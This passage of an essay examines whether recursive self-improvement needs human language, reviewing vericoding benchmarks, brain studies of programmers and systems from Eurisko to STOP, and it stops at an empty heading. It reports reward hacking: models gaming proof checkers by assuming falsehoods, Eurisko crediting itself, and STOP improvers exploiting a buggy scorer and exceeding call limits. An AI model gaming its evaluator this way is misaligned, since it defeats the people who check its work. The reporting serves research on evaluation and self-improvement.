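Wolfram gave no success rate, and his examples were short requests to a language that already had built-in functions for much of what they asked. One reader commented that the related system Wolfram|Alpha gave the value of pi when asked for it by name, but gave only information about circumferences when asked to calculate the ratio of a circle's diameter to its circumference. Still, language models have largely borne out his forecast that people would one day routinely program in English. His observation about obvious interpretations also fits Steinberg's objection quite well. An interpretation is obvious only to someone who knows what people usually want, and the system needed some of that knowledge to rank one reading above the rest. Wolfram also relied on a human check, and wanted the generated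 programs to be short and readable so that users could easily tell whether they had got what they asked for.

### Why self-improvement might be an exception

Payroll clerks, hotel guests and oil analysts all want software for purposes outside computing. When a program's job is to improve programs, its subject is programming, so the subject expert and the programmer, who are separate people in Rich and Waters' accounting example, are the same person. A computer can time its own code, measure its memory use, count the tests it passes and calculate the error in its predictions without any facts about tax or geology.

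This reply works best when the goal is to do the same thing faster. The old program can then serve as the specification, since the new one only has to return the same output for every input. Steinberg's objection concerns specifications much simpler than the program, whereas this one is exactly as complicated. The code already contains every decision about holidays and part months, and a system can preserve those decisions, including any mistakes, without knowing their purpose. Balzer and colleagues likewise separated behaviour from optimisation when they proposed that users first settle what a program does and programmers then optimise it with tools guaranteed not to change its behaviour.

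Choosing a benchmark requires some knowledge of the world. A change that makes a program faster on one kind of input often makes it slower on another, so whoever picks the inputs for timing needs to know roughly what inputs the program will receive in use. A system can avoid much of this problem by recording the inputs it receives and timing itself on those. But past inputs become a poor guide if the system is acquiring new abilities and taking on different work.

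Using the old program as the specification also limits what the new one can do. If the new program must always return the same outputs, it cannot solve anything that the old one could not have solved with more time. Hall points out that a difference in speed between two computers does not imply a difference in what they can ultimately do, though he admits that this is hard to keep in mind when imagining a machine that reads a book with full comprehension in one second. Speed can matter a great deal in practice, because a faster search can meet a deadline that a slower one would miss. But a system on its way to general intelligence eventually has to give better answers than its predecessor did, and the old program does not define what counts as better.

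### "More intelligent" and its substitutes

At this point the builder needs a measure of intelligence. Formal definitions do exist. The best known is one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, which gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ ranges over all computable environments that give a bounded total reward, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Simple environments therefore count for more than complicated ones. The definition is exact and contains no facts about the Earth or its inhabitants. Nobody can calculate it, because no program can find K(μ) in general and the sum has infinitely many terms. K also depends on the choice of programming language, so two people using different languages may rank the same two agents differently. Researchers have not agreed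 on this definition or any other, and a self-improving system would have to replace it with something it can compute.

A system can compute a proxy objective, which is a measurable substitute for the real goal. The system can meet the proxy without achieving that goal. The usual proxy is a test score. As with the speed benchmark discussed earlier, a program could get full marks by storing the answers, unless the builder keeps some of the problems hidden. Even then, the score only reflects the kinds of problem that the test's writers thought of, and choosing those problems well takes a good deal of knowledge about what the system is for.

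Using prediction error as the goal requires people to choose almost nothing except the data. If a program gives probability *p* to the word that actually comes next in a text, its error on that word is −log₂ *p* bits. A probability of one half gives an error of 1 bit, and a probability of one eighth gives 3. The average over a text the program has not seen before is an exact score that a machine can calculate without understanding the text. Reducing the score is much harder than calculating it. A program is better at predicting the end of "The toy box was too big to fit in the" if it has learned the sizes of things, which is the knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought no translating machine could have.

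Developers train language models on this goal, at least at first. The goal is exact, so it satisfies premise 1, but a program trained on it learns human language because that is what the data contain. A builder who wanted to avoid language could instead train a system to predict recordings from cameras or machinery. So a builder can state the goal without knowledge of the world, even if the system needs such knowledge to reach it. Prediction error is also a proxy, since a program can predict text very well and be poor at carrying out a long task. This is one reason developers later train their models against other measures.

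A measure that works well enough for occasional checks often fails once a search procedure optimises it. The procedure keeps any change that raises the score, including changes that exploit a gap between the score and what the builder meant. The builder therefore has to specify the goal as carefully as in a contract with Rich and Waters' adversary, even if nothing in the system intends to cheat. Rich and Waters wanted an automatic programmer to make a good-faith effort to satisfy the spirit of its instructions, which would require it to know what people generally care about.

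### Programs from formal specifications

Recent experiments give some idea of what a system can do once somebody has written an exact specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write a program from a formal specification and prove that the program meets it. They call this vericoding, in contrast to vibe coding, where a model works from a description in ordinary language. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark built on classical algorithms, likewise separates the specification from the code that implements it and the proof that the code meets it.

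Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in three languages. In Dafny and Verus, which works with the programming language Rust, an automatic solver does much of the proving. In Lean, a model has to write the steps that guide the proof. Nine models available in 2025 each got five attempts on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Tasks in the main test | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
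|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 27% |

The last column gives the rates that people usually cite, although no single model came near them. The models wrote plausible code easily and mostly failed on the proofs. Bursuc and colleagues think Lean came last partly because developers had trained the models much less on proofs about code than on proofs in mathematics. The rates are probably out of date. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where the code already existed and only the proof was missing, the best result was 68% in June 2024, and one model reached 89% about a year later.

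A specification can be short even when the task is hard. One task in the benchmark asks for a program that takes two binary numbers, each written as a list of zeros and ones, and returns their sum in the same form. This specification fits in a few lines and requires no knowledge of the world, though it leaves open how many padding zeros the answer may have. The task belongs to a group about arithmetic on large numbers, which was among the hardest in the benchmark. With ten attempts each, the nine models together solved 48% of the group in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

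Bursuc and colleagues also tested whether an English description helps, by giving the models the original description along with the formal specification for only one group of tasks. In Dafny, the share of 157 tasks that at least one model solved fell from 87.3% to 86.6%, and in Verus it fell from 46.8% to 37.8%. Some models did slightly better with the description and others did worse, and the researchers found no statistically significant improvement.

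This supports premise 1 in a limited way. When the formal specification is complete, an English description of the same thing seems to add nothing useful. But the result does not show that a system without language could have done the work, because all nine models had already learned English. The specifications also contain names made from English words. In the binary task, the condition that a list holds only zeros and ones is named "valid_bitstr", which a model trained on human writing can use as a hint.

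The informal goals also had to be turned into formal specifications. In many cases, language models did this by translating English documentation or programming exercises into logic. When the researchers inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. In roughly a quarter of the sample, the checker had accepted a correct proof of something other than what the original author meant. The researchers found these problems by comparing the specifications with the intent, and further proofs would not have revealed them.

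They also had to guard the evaluator against the models. A model can get past a proof checker by assuming something false, from which any conclusion follows, or by replacing the condition the program must satisfy with "true". The researchers blocked both. They also withheld the unit tests, because a model that sees them can easily write code to fit them. The first two loopholes are easy to close in a formal language, since a machine can check that the specification has not changed and that the proof assumes nothing extra. These checks don't catch a loophole in the specification itself, because a program that exploits it still meets the specification.

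The programs in the benchmark are small, and most need fewer than 100 lines. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that uses the benchmark as its main broad test, adds a second test in which a system must complete or repair proofs inside an existing codebase. Bursuc and colleagues would like to see formal specifications for something closer to ordinary work, such as SWE-bench, which gives a model a problem that a user has described in English on the software site GitHub, then runs the project's own tests on the model's repair. These tests check only a sample of what the user wanted. A repair may pass even though it breaks something nobody tested, or a sound repair may fail because it words an error message differently from the developer's version. A system that improved itself by raising its score on these tests would be pursuing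 a proxy objective, even though each test is exact.

### Which goals a builder can write down

A builder can state exactly the goal of making a program use less time or memory without changing its behaviour. The same is true of any goal where a machine can completely check the answer, such as finding a factor of a given number, a proof of a given theorem or a program that meets a given formal specification. Solving more of these checkable problems within a fixed time is also an exact goal. It requires more than doing the old work faster, because the system may have to find methods its predecessor lacked. Self-improvement of this kind is much more like factoring than payroll, so Steinberg's objection has little force against it.

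Prediction error and scores on fixed tests can be defined just as exactly, but a lower error or a higher score does not necessarily mean a more intelligent system. Even if it does at first, that may change as the system learns to exploit the measure. Nobody has an exact definition of "more intelligent", "better at research" or "more useful to the people who built it". If one of these is the real goal, somebody has to keep comparing the measure with it and correcting the measure when they diverge.

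A system with a restricted interface can take part in that correction only in a small way. Maas and Suppes' robot could ask its teacher whether to stop at a given step, and the teacher could answer because a finished sum is easy to recognise. It is much harder to recognise which of two versions of a general problem-solver has better judgement, especially if neither can explain what it did.

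## Whether skill at programming depends on skill at language

A system with an exactly stated goal still has to write the code, and according to Premise 2, it can do so without the understanding people use in conversation. Yudkowsky went further, suggesting that people program badly because they lack a sensory ability that a machine could have, and that a machine with this ability might outdo them while its general intelligence was still far below theirs.

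### A sense for code

In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) compared a sense for code to the visual cortex, which turns signals from the eyes into edges and surfaces. A person reading a tic-tac-toe program works out what each line should do, then infers what the whole program does. Unless the program is very small, the reader soon loses track and starts reasoning about what the code is supposed to do instead of the code itself. A machine with a "codic cortex" would take in all the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory, and notice its features as directly as people notice an edge.

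One of Yudkowsky's examples is a pointer, which holds the address of something in memory. A program that follows an empty pointer usually crashes. A codic cortex would detect that a line follows a pointer without checking it, and whether the rest of the program guarantees that the pointer is never empty. Yudkowsky suggested building such perceptions by simulating each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, which requires no English and would give a rough picture of what the line does.

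Yudkowsky distinguished perceiving code from writing it. An optimising compiler detects some of the features that a codic cortex, his proposed sensory modality for code, would detect. He did not count the compiler as a codic cortex because it is not part of a larger system that forms concepts from what it detects. To write a program that plays tic-tac-toe, that larger system would first have to form a concept of the game and connect it with features of the code.

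Yudkowsky (*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, 2002) used colour vision to work out which features a sense for code should extract. Natural surfaces differ in roughly five to seven ways in how they reflect light, but the human eye has only three kinds of colour receptor. Natural lighting varies in three ways, so three kinds are just enough to correct for it, and a fruit looks the same red at noon and at sunset. Yudkowsky concluded that a sense is mainly for recognising what stays the same. A sense for code should therefore show that a recursive Fibonacci program and one that uses a loop are "the same piece of code".

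In the Fibonacci sequence, which begins 0, 1, each later number is the sum of the two before it. To calculate F(30), the simplest recursive program calls itself to get F(29) and F(28), and each of those calls makes two more, for a total of about 2.7 million calls. A loop needs 29 additions. A system improving its own code has to recognize that the two programs give the same answers and that one is much slower. Yudkowsky compared the two programs to a chess pawn seen from two angles, a comparison that works here if a difference in running time counts as a difference in angle.

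He claimed that a mind with a sense for code might exceed human programmers "with relatively primitive general intelligence". He listed this as a probable advantage of artificial minds but had no system to demonstrate it. He also expected a young AI to start with small parts of itself, using clear measures of performance that its programmers supplied and probably explained. A sense for code would make programming easier, but the system would still need some general intelligence to use what it perceived.

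### Objections to the analogy

Vision can discard detail because the physical world is repetitive. One patch of a painted wall is much like the next, so people can treat the whole wall as a single surface. But in a program, one wrong character can cause a crash or let an intruder in. Some programmers who discussed the proposal therefore doubted that a sense for code could be anything more than skill at logic. Others replied that the sense was supposed to lose detail. Someone who recognises the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers by crossing out multiples, remembers that the code finds primes but not how it arranges the loops.

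However, recognising a program that finds primes is easier than telling a correct one from one with a subtle fault. Programmers hold contests to write code that looks innocent but does something malicious. Rice's theorem also rules out a sense for code that could reliably tell what every program does, whereas detecting an edge takes about the same small amount of computation in every image. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this problem, as he thought a sense that worked equally well on every possible program would probably be extracting the wrong information, because human vision works only on the kinds of scene people encounter. A seed AI would mostly read code written by its builders and by itself, and neither has a reason to disguise it.

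This is a fair answer to the mathematical objection, but a system that modifies itself thousands of times will eventually meet a subtle fault that its sense misses. It would still need an evaluator to test each change or prove it correct, and the sense would only help it find changes worth testing.

The system also needs some way to record what a piece of code does. A description such as "finds primes" relies on human language. One proposed alternative was to attach a shorter, slower program that gives the same results, such as one that finds primes by trying every possible divisor. This requires no human language, but it works only where a much simpler equivalent exists. The payroll program discussed earlier has none, because its complications come from tax law and holidays.

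Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* argues that the proposal confuses bookkeeping, which computers already do much faster than people, with the hard part of programming. The hard part is inventing concepts and understanding whatever the program has to simulate or control. People have sped up their programming this way, so that a few lines now do what took a box of punched cards in the 1970s. To improve its own code significantly, an AI would have to outdo specialists who have spent their careers on the many techniques that go into AI. The essay calls programming "AI-complete" and says a specialised organ for it is unlikely.

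Language models have weakened that last claim, since they became strong programmers before machines could do many ordinary human jobs. But writing a program still requires understanding its subject, which Rich and Waters also emphasised. A sense for code might supply most of that understanding when the subject is sorting or memory use, but not when it is accounting.

### What the brain does with code

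If programming drew heavily on language, reading code should activate the brain areas that people use for sentences. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. They scanned 24 adults who knew Python and 19 who knew ScratchJr, a children's programming language made of pictures that control a cartoon character. Participants read some problems as code and others as English descriptions of the same steps, and predicted the result of each. Comparing the two separates the brain activity involved in reading code from the activity involved in carrying out the steps, such as adding up a list.

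The researchers located two networks in each person's brain. The language network responds more to sentences than to invented words. The multiple demand network responds to many kinds of difficult task, and they located it by having people memorise the positions of squares. Code in both Python and ScratchJr activated the multiple demand network more strongly than the equivalent English did. The language network responded much less to code than to English. It responded somewhat more to Python than to invented words, but its responses to ScratchJr and invented words did not reliably differ.

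Half the Python problems had Japanese variable names instead of English ones. This made no detectable difference to activity in the language network, even for the 18 people who knew no Japanese. The problems were short and used only basic constructions, so participants could get the answer by following every step, and they may have ignored the names. Nobody can follow every step of a program of a hundred thousand lines, so its readers probably depend much more on what the names mean.

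*Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, a Johns Hopkins study, found a similar result in more experienced people, fifteen programmers with at least five years' experience. The brain network they used to understand code overlapped with the one for formal logic and, to a lesser degree, the one for mathematics, but was distinct from the language network. There is less evidence on writing code. *Reading and Calculation Neural Systems and Their Weighted Adaptive Use*, a review, describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which writing code involved right-hemisphere regions for planning and spatial ability, and the brain activity was quite different from that for writing prose.

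Some researchers still see a smaller role for language. Liu and Bedny (2022), from the same laboratory as the study of fifteen programmers, argue in *Language system contributes to 'gist' extraction during code comprehension* that the language system helps readers get the general idea of a piece of code. If so, language may matter more for finding one's way around a large program than for following ten lines exactly.

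OneNeuro Initiative's *Researchers watched students' brains as they learned to program* (2025) describes how a Johns Hopkins team scanned beginners before and after a semester of Python. Before the course, frontal and parietal regions that people use for logic responded when the students read algorithms in plain English. After it, the same regions responded when the students read code. The course seems to have given the students a new notation for an ability they already had. But the students first understood the algorithms by reading English, and a machine without language would have to learn them some other way.

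### Who learns fastest

In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues (2020) analysed results from 36 adults with no programming experience who took ten 45-minute Python lessons on the website Codecademy. Before the lessons, the participants took tests of reasoning, memory, numeracy and aptitude for learning a foreign language. The researchers measured how quickly the participants learned, how well they wrote a program to play rock-paper-scissors, and how much they remembered in a multiple-choice test.

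| Test before the lessons | Speed of learning | Quality of the program | Multiple-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar puzzles) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Language aptitude | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Numeracy | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The numbers are correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Language aptitude and numeracy have almost equal correlations. But when the researchers combined the tests to predict the results, reasoning and memory accounted for an average of 34% of the variation between people, language aptitude for 17%, and numeracy for only 2%.

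Most of the gap between language and numeracy comes from how the combined analysis works. It adds one test at a time and credits each with only the variation that the earlier ones left unexplained. People who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so a test added late gets little credit even if, by itself, it predicts the results nearly as well as an earlier one. The 17% is also an average of very different figures. The analysis credited language aptitude with 43% of the variation in speed, 9% in program quality, and none in the multiple-choice score. All of these percentages are uncertain because the study included only 36 people.

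This study and the brain-scan study measured different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Prat and colleagues asked which beginners learn fastest, whereas Ivanova and colleagues asked which parts of the brain people use once they can program. The Python learners worked through written lessons, and in the combined analysis their language aptitude predicted their learning speed much better than the quality of their final programs. Ivanova and colleagues allow that language may help people learn to program even if they can later read code without it.

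Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was the best single predictor of all three results in the table. This is consistent with the other study, because neuroscientists associate that ability with the multiple demand network. Neither study included anyone without a language, so the aptitude scores show only that some people with normal language learn new rules and symbols more easily than others.

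Names do affect readers in some settings. Kuo and Prat (2024), in *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses to violations in form*, recorded electrical activity in 45 programmers' brains as they read lines of Python piece by piece. A name that did not fit the meaning of the others produced a response within about half a second in both novices and experts, even though it made little or no difference to what the code did. Grammatical errors produced a later response, which was stronger in better programmers. Similar responses occur with mathematics and music, so they do not show that the language network is active. The participants also had to judge whether each line was acceptable, which gave them more reason to notice odd names than Ivanova's participants had.

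### Thought after language is lost

Brain scans can show whether an area is active during a task, but not whether people need that area to do it. People who have lost language provide stronger evidence. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews cases of severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Some people with the condition could no longer understand or produce sentences but could still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, follow formal logic and understand what others believed. Conversely, people with certain genetic disorders have nearly typical language along with intellectual disability.

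The review's evidence about code comes from imaging, including the Python and ScratchJr study, which Fedorenko co-authored. The aphasia cases concern other kinds of reasoning. They make it likely, but don't establish, that an experienced programmer could lose language and keep some skill at programming. These patients had also spent years learning through language before their injuries.

Children who grow up with little language are closer to the machine Friedenbach had in mind. Some deaf children of hearing parents go for years without a language they can perceive. Fedorenko and colleagues report that such people can still learn mathematics, reason about relations and learn a great deal about the world. However, lacking language harms many aspects of their cognition and delays some kinds of reasoning, partly because language is an important source of information. Unlike a new program, these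 children also have human brains and bodies and live among other people.

Watumull disputes the distinction between language and thought in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, arguing that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. The argument draws on aesthetics and linguistic theory, and it is hard to reconcile with patients who reason well after losing the ability to use language. If Watumull only means that some structure resembling grammar underlies complex thought, a self-improving program could have such a structure without knowing any human language.

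### Machines that learned from code

AlphaDev, a system that DeepMind presented in 2023, found new sorting routines without using human language. Its developers turned programming into a game in which each move added one instruction in assembly code, the low-level notation just above a processor's binary code. The score depended on whether the program sorted test inputs correctly and how fast it ran. AlphaDev searched through possible moves with the help of a neural network that learned which ones were promising. The network received the program so far and the contents of the processor's memory after that program ran, which is fairly close to Yudkowsky's idea of perceiving code through its effects.

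AlphaDev found a routine for sorting three items that was one instruction shorter than the best human version, and its developers added its routines to a standard library for the programming language C++. They reported speed gains of up to 70% on very short lists but only about 1.7% on lists of more than 250,000 items. AlphaDev is a clear case of better-than-human programming without language. But the routines contained only a few dozen instructions, and AlphaDev depended on people to choose sorting as the task, design the game and write the evaluator.

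For larger programs, the best evidence comes from language models. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex, which learned from 159 gigabytes of Python files. The developers compared training on code from scratch with starting from GPT-3, which had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text. They expected GPT-3's knowledge of English to help, because the test problems included English descriptions, but they found no improvement, possibly because there was so much code to learn from. The models that started from GPT-3 did learn faster, so the developers used that method from then on.

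*Code Llama* (2023) found a more lasting advantage from earlier training. The researchers took Llama 2, which had been trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and trained it on 500 billion more, about 85% of them code. They also trained a model of the same design from scratch on the same 500 billion tokens. By the end, the second model predicted its training data only as well as the first had about halfway through, 240 billion tokens earlier.

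That greatly reduces the training needed by someone who already has Llama 2, but not by someone who would have to build it first, since the earlier training used four times as many tokens as the whole code stage. Llama 2's training text also included 80 billion tokens of code, so the head start did not come from ordinary language alone. Together, the two comparisons suggest that a model can learn to program without separate training on ordinary text, though it takes longer. Whether it catches up may depend on how much code it is trained on.

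### The English inside code

Neither comparison tested a machine without language. Program files contain a lot of English, because programmers write comments, documentation and error messages and choose names such as "days_until_payday". The version of Codex trained from scratch did as well as the version built on GPT-3 on test problems that were partly in English, so it must have learned the necessary English from Python files. The experiment shows that a programming model does not need English text beyond what program files contain, but not that it can do without English.

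Suppose a function called "days_until_payday" has inputs called "today" and "holidays". If somebody renames the function "f" and the inputs "a" and "b", the computer still runs it the same way. A reader can still see that it counts forward from one value and skips any values that appear in a list. But the reader would struggle to tell from the code alone that the values are dates, that the list contains public holidays, or that the function counts the days until payday.

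Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models summarising code without meaningful names tended to describe it line by line instead of explaining its purpose. The models also became worse at predicting the code's output, although names don't affect it. Le and colleagues attributed this partly to models having memorised familiar patterns of names. The result shows that today's models rely on names, but not that every possible programmer must. These models had learned from code in which the names were nearly always helpful, and AlphaDev's instructions contained no such names.

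A stricter experiment would remove every comment and replace every name in the code before training. It would set problems as formal specifications or as examples of inputs and outputs. Keywords such as "while" could stay, because the model can learn what they do by running programs. A model trained this way might become good at algorithms without learning what most business software is for.

Language models also use words for reasoning, and usually write out intermediate steps in English before they answer, perhaps because their training encouraged it. In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a small model to feed its internal state back into itself for several steps at a time instead of writing words. It did better than a version that wrote its steps out on logic puzzles that required searching through many possibilities, but worse on school mathematics problems. The model had first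 learned from English text, so the experiment only tested the form that reasoning takes, not whether it can develop without language. AlphaDev's search is better evidence that a machine can reason about programs without ever having learned language, at least when the programs are tiny.

### Which tasks survive

Lacking human language affects some programming tasks much more than others. The table is for a system that reasons well about code, can run programs and has never learned a human language.

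| Task | How the system can check its work | What it loses without language |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten a routine that sorts a few numbers | Run it on every possible order and time it | Almost nothing |
| Write a program from a complete formal specification | Use a proof checker | Published methods and helpful names |
| Find the cause of a crash | Repeat the crash, then run the repaired program | Comments that explain how the code should work |
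| Use an unfamiliar library of code | Call its functions and observe the results | The manual, including warnings about rare failures |
| Replace a large old program | Compare its outputs with the old ones | The reasons for strange special cases |
| Fix what a user has complained about | Run whatever tests exist | The complaint |
| Decide what a new program should do | Wait for people's reactions | Nearly everything |

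Premise 2 is well supported for the first two tasks. AlphaDev did the first, and Bursuc and colleagues found that adding an English description to a complete specification did not reliably help, though their models already knew English. For the tasks in the middle of the table, the system can often experiment instead of reading, but this is slower and may miss dangers. For example, a system that can't read the manual may have to fill a disk to learn that a function fails when the disk is full. For the last two tasks, the information is in people's heads or their messages, and a system can't recover it through skill with code.

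A self-improving system would meet several of these tasks in its own source code. It could speed up a search routine without knowing any English. But its builders would have written the first version with names and comments meant for one another, and it would depend on compilers and libraries that other people had also documented for human readers. If a system that knew no English found an odd two-second delay in its own code, it could remove the delay and measure the effect, but it could not read the comment explaining that the delay stopped a cooling fan from failing.

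## Programs that have improved themselves, and how much language they used

Premise 3 requires each improvement to make later ones easier to find, and removing one delay would not satisfy it. Researchers have been trying to build programs that improve themselves in this way since at least the 1970s, and most of their designs use the same loop. The system proposes a change to a program, an evaluator scores the result, and the system keeps or discards the change, then repeats the process from the version it kept.

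Human language can enter this loop through the goal, the evaluator or the proposer, which is the part that suggests changes. A system that randomly alters a sorting routine and times the result uses no human language. If a language model suggests the alterations instead, language enters through the proposer, though the timing test still uses none.

Improvements can compound only if the loop changes the part of the system that proposes improvements, or something that part uses. So it matters which parts of each system the loop could not change.

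### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat wrote AM, the Automated Mathematician, at Stanford University in the mid-1970s. It started with about a hundred basic concepts, such as sets and lists, and some 250 rules of thumb, or heuristics. Its search for new concepts and conjectures used no English. The heuristics created new concepts by altering the definitions of old ones, and scored each for how interesting it looked. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases. AM arrived at the primes by looking at numbers with unusually few divisors, and went on to conjecture that every number has a unique prime factorisation.

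AM then stopped making discoveries, because heuristics that suited sets worked poorly on the numbers it had derived from them. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as concepts too, so it could change its own proposer by altering its heuristics, including those that altered other heuristics. With a lot of help from Lenat, Eurisko designed fleets for the war game Traveller that won a national tournament in 1981 and, under changed rules, again in 1982. It also produced a heuristic that raised its own score by listing itself as a discoverer of other valuable heuristics. Eurisko eventually stalled too.

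In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why small changes to code worked better for mathematical concepts than for heuristics. AM stored each concept as a few lines of Lisp, a language that suits mathematics well, so a small change to one simple mathematical idea often produced another. For example, two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of each list is equal. Removing the condition on the first items leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length, which is a step towards the idea of number. Heuristics needed much longer code, which small changes usually ruined. Lenat got further by splitting each heuristic into many short, labelled parts that Eurisko could sensibly change one at a time.

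On this explanation, the stall came from the part of the program that proposed changes. As the programs grew longer, fewer of the possible changes were worth testing, and a faster computer would have helped only for a while. Lenat concluded that his programs had too little knowledge. Rather than teach the program English, in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in formal logic.

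### Evolution, proof and experience

AutoML-Zero, which Google researchers presented in 2020, used far more computing power for blind search. It represented each learning algorithm as three short programs: one to set up the memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the correct answer. Each instruction was a basic mathematical operation, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The search started with empty programs. In each round, it copied the best algorithm in a small sample, changed the copy at random, scored it on simple image-classification tasks and discarded the oldest algorithm in the population.

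AutoML-Zero rediscovered small neural networks and the standard way of training them, then added several refinements. Its best algorithm classified about 84% of unseen images correctly, compared with about 82% for a simple network that people had designed. However, acceptable algorithms could be as rare as one in a trillion candidates, even for easy tasks. The search also never used the learning algorithms it found, so its changes remained random throughout. AutoML-Zero shows that a program can improve AI methods without language, but it does not test whether such improvements compound.

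The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would replace trial and error with proof. Its designer states the goal as a formula for expected future reward and supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the starting program and the environment. The machine then searches for a proof that switching to a new program now will bring more reward than continuing to search, and it switches when it finds one. It may rewrite any of its software in this way, including the proof search. If the axioms are true, a proven switch is the best available move, because the proof has already taken into account the better programs the machine might find by continuing to search.

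This design needs no human language, but nobody has used it to produce a substantial improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the difficulty. A tool for running tests can help an AI that writes code, but a tool designed for one setup can confuse the AI in another. Whether the tool helps depends on how developers trained the AI and what work it is doing, and no practical set of axioms covers that.

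*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA, a system that grows from a small seed of code by learning from experience. In the first experiment, the seed contained commands for moving a hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing, and models of their effects. As it runs, AERA adds models that predict events and drops those that perform poorly. Its designers barred it from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, so it could not remove the constraints they had set.

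The system watched two people giving each other instructions about coloured blocks. After about two and a half minutes, it could take either role without error. In a harder experiment, it watched about 20 hours of interviews about recycling, with a vocabulary of 100 words and no grammar supplied. Nivel and colleagues report that it then performed correctly as either interviewer or interviewee.

Of the systems built without a language model, AERA is probably the closest to Friedenbach's plan, and it learned a little English. But the researchers gave it a speech recogniser, and its seed for the interviews rewarded the interviewee for speaking and the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak. The two people it watched were among its developers. The experiments measured how well it learned each task, not whether learning one made it faster at learning the next, so they provide little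 evidence about premise 3, despite the paper's title.

### The bootstrap fallacy

By 2007, so many learning programs had stalled that a fairly large group of AI researchers thought the idea of unlimited self-improvement was mistaken in principle. Hall reports that they called it the "bootstrap fallacy" and gives their arguments. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. People learn quickly as children and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. Genetic programming, which evolves code, had reached the same limit as AM and Eurisko. More generally, a program must start with strong assumptions about what it will find in order to learn quickly, and those assumptions limit what it can learn.

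Hall accepted this as a description of past programs but not as a law about future ones. Evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, and by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. The example of the scientific community convinced Hall most. A scientist has a limited memory, eventually dies, and may get stuck in one way of seeing a subject, but a community can go on indefinitely and contains people with different assumptions, some of which turn out to be right. For example, Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift went against the orthodoxy of his field. Hall argued that anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can build a community of them.

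This is a reasonable answer to the claim that unlimited improvement is impossible, but it assumes a machine that already has human-level intelligence, so it doesn't apply to a seed AI still far below that level. Hall thought that AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists, and work as a community, before self-improvement could continue without limit. His best example, human scientists, depends on both language and outside evidence, because scientists pass on their results in words and test them against the world.

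Hall expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI. Language models reversed that order, and in 2023 researchers began using them to propose changes to programs.

### STOP

A language model often solves a problem better if a program calls it several times and selects from its answers. Researchers call such a program scaffolding. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a simple piece of scaffolding called an improver. It takes a program and a scoring function, asks the model for better versions of the program, and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. If I_t is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model, then

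I_t = I_(t−1)(û, I_(t−1), L)

The previous improver appears twice, first as the program that does the improving and then as the program to be improved. The function û scores an improver by the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of test tasks.

In the main test, each example was a string of ten bits. Its label showed whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions was odd or even, and some labels were wrong. The solution had to label new strings correctly. With GPT-4, the average score rose over the first few rounds. GPT-4 suggested adding several established search methods to the improver, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. An improver trained only on this task also beat the original on five others. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a type of logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

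When the researchers used GPT-3.5 or the open model Mixtral instead, average performance fell. Only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 usually had sensible ideas but implemented them too simply or incorrectly. Some of its changes were harmless in a short test solution but damaged the improver's longer code, much as small changes had ruined Lenat's longer heuristics. Both weaker models understood English, so understanding English was not enough to sustain self-improvement.

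Zelikman and colleagues normally gave the model the essential source code of the scoring function. When they described the goal only in English, the model found non-trivial improvements less often. Exact code worked better than English for stating this goal, even though the model had learned from human writing. But the code also had to be correct. An early version compared two lists of answers without checking their dimensions, which let one solution reach an "accuracy" of over 1000%. The researchers also limited the number of calls to the model. Before they enforced the limits strictly, programs that exceeded them scored better, so the improver selected those programs.

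### The Darwin Gödel Machine

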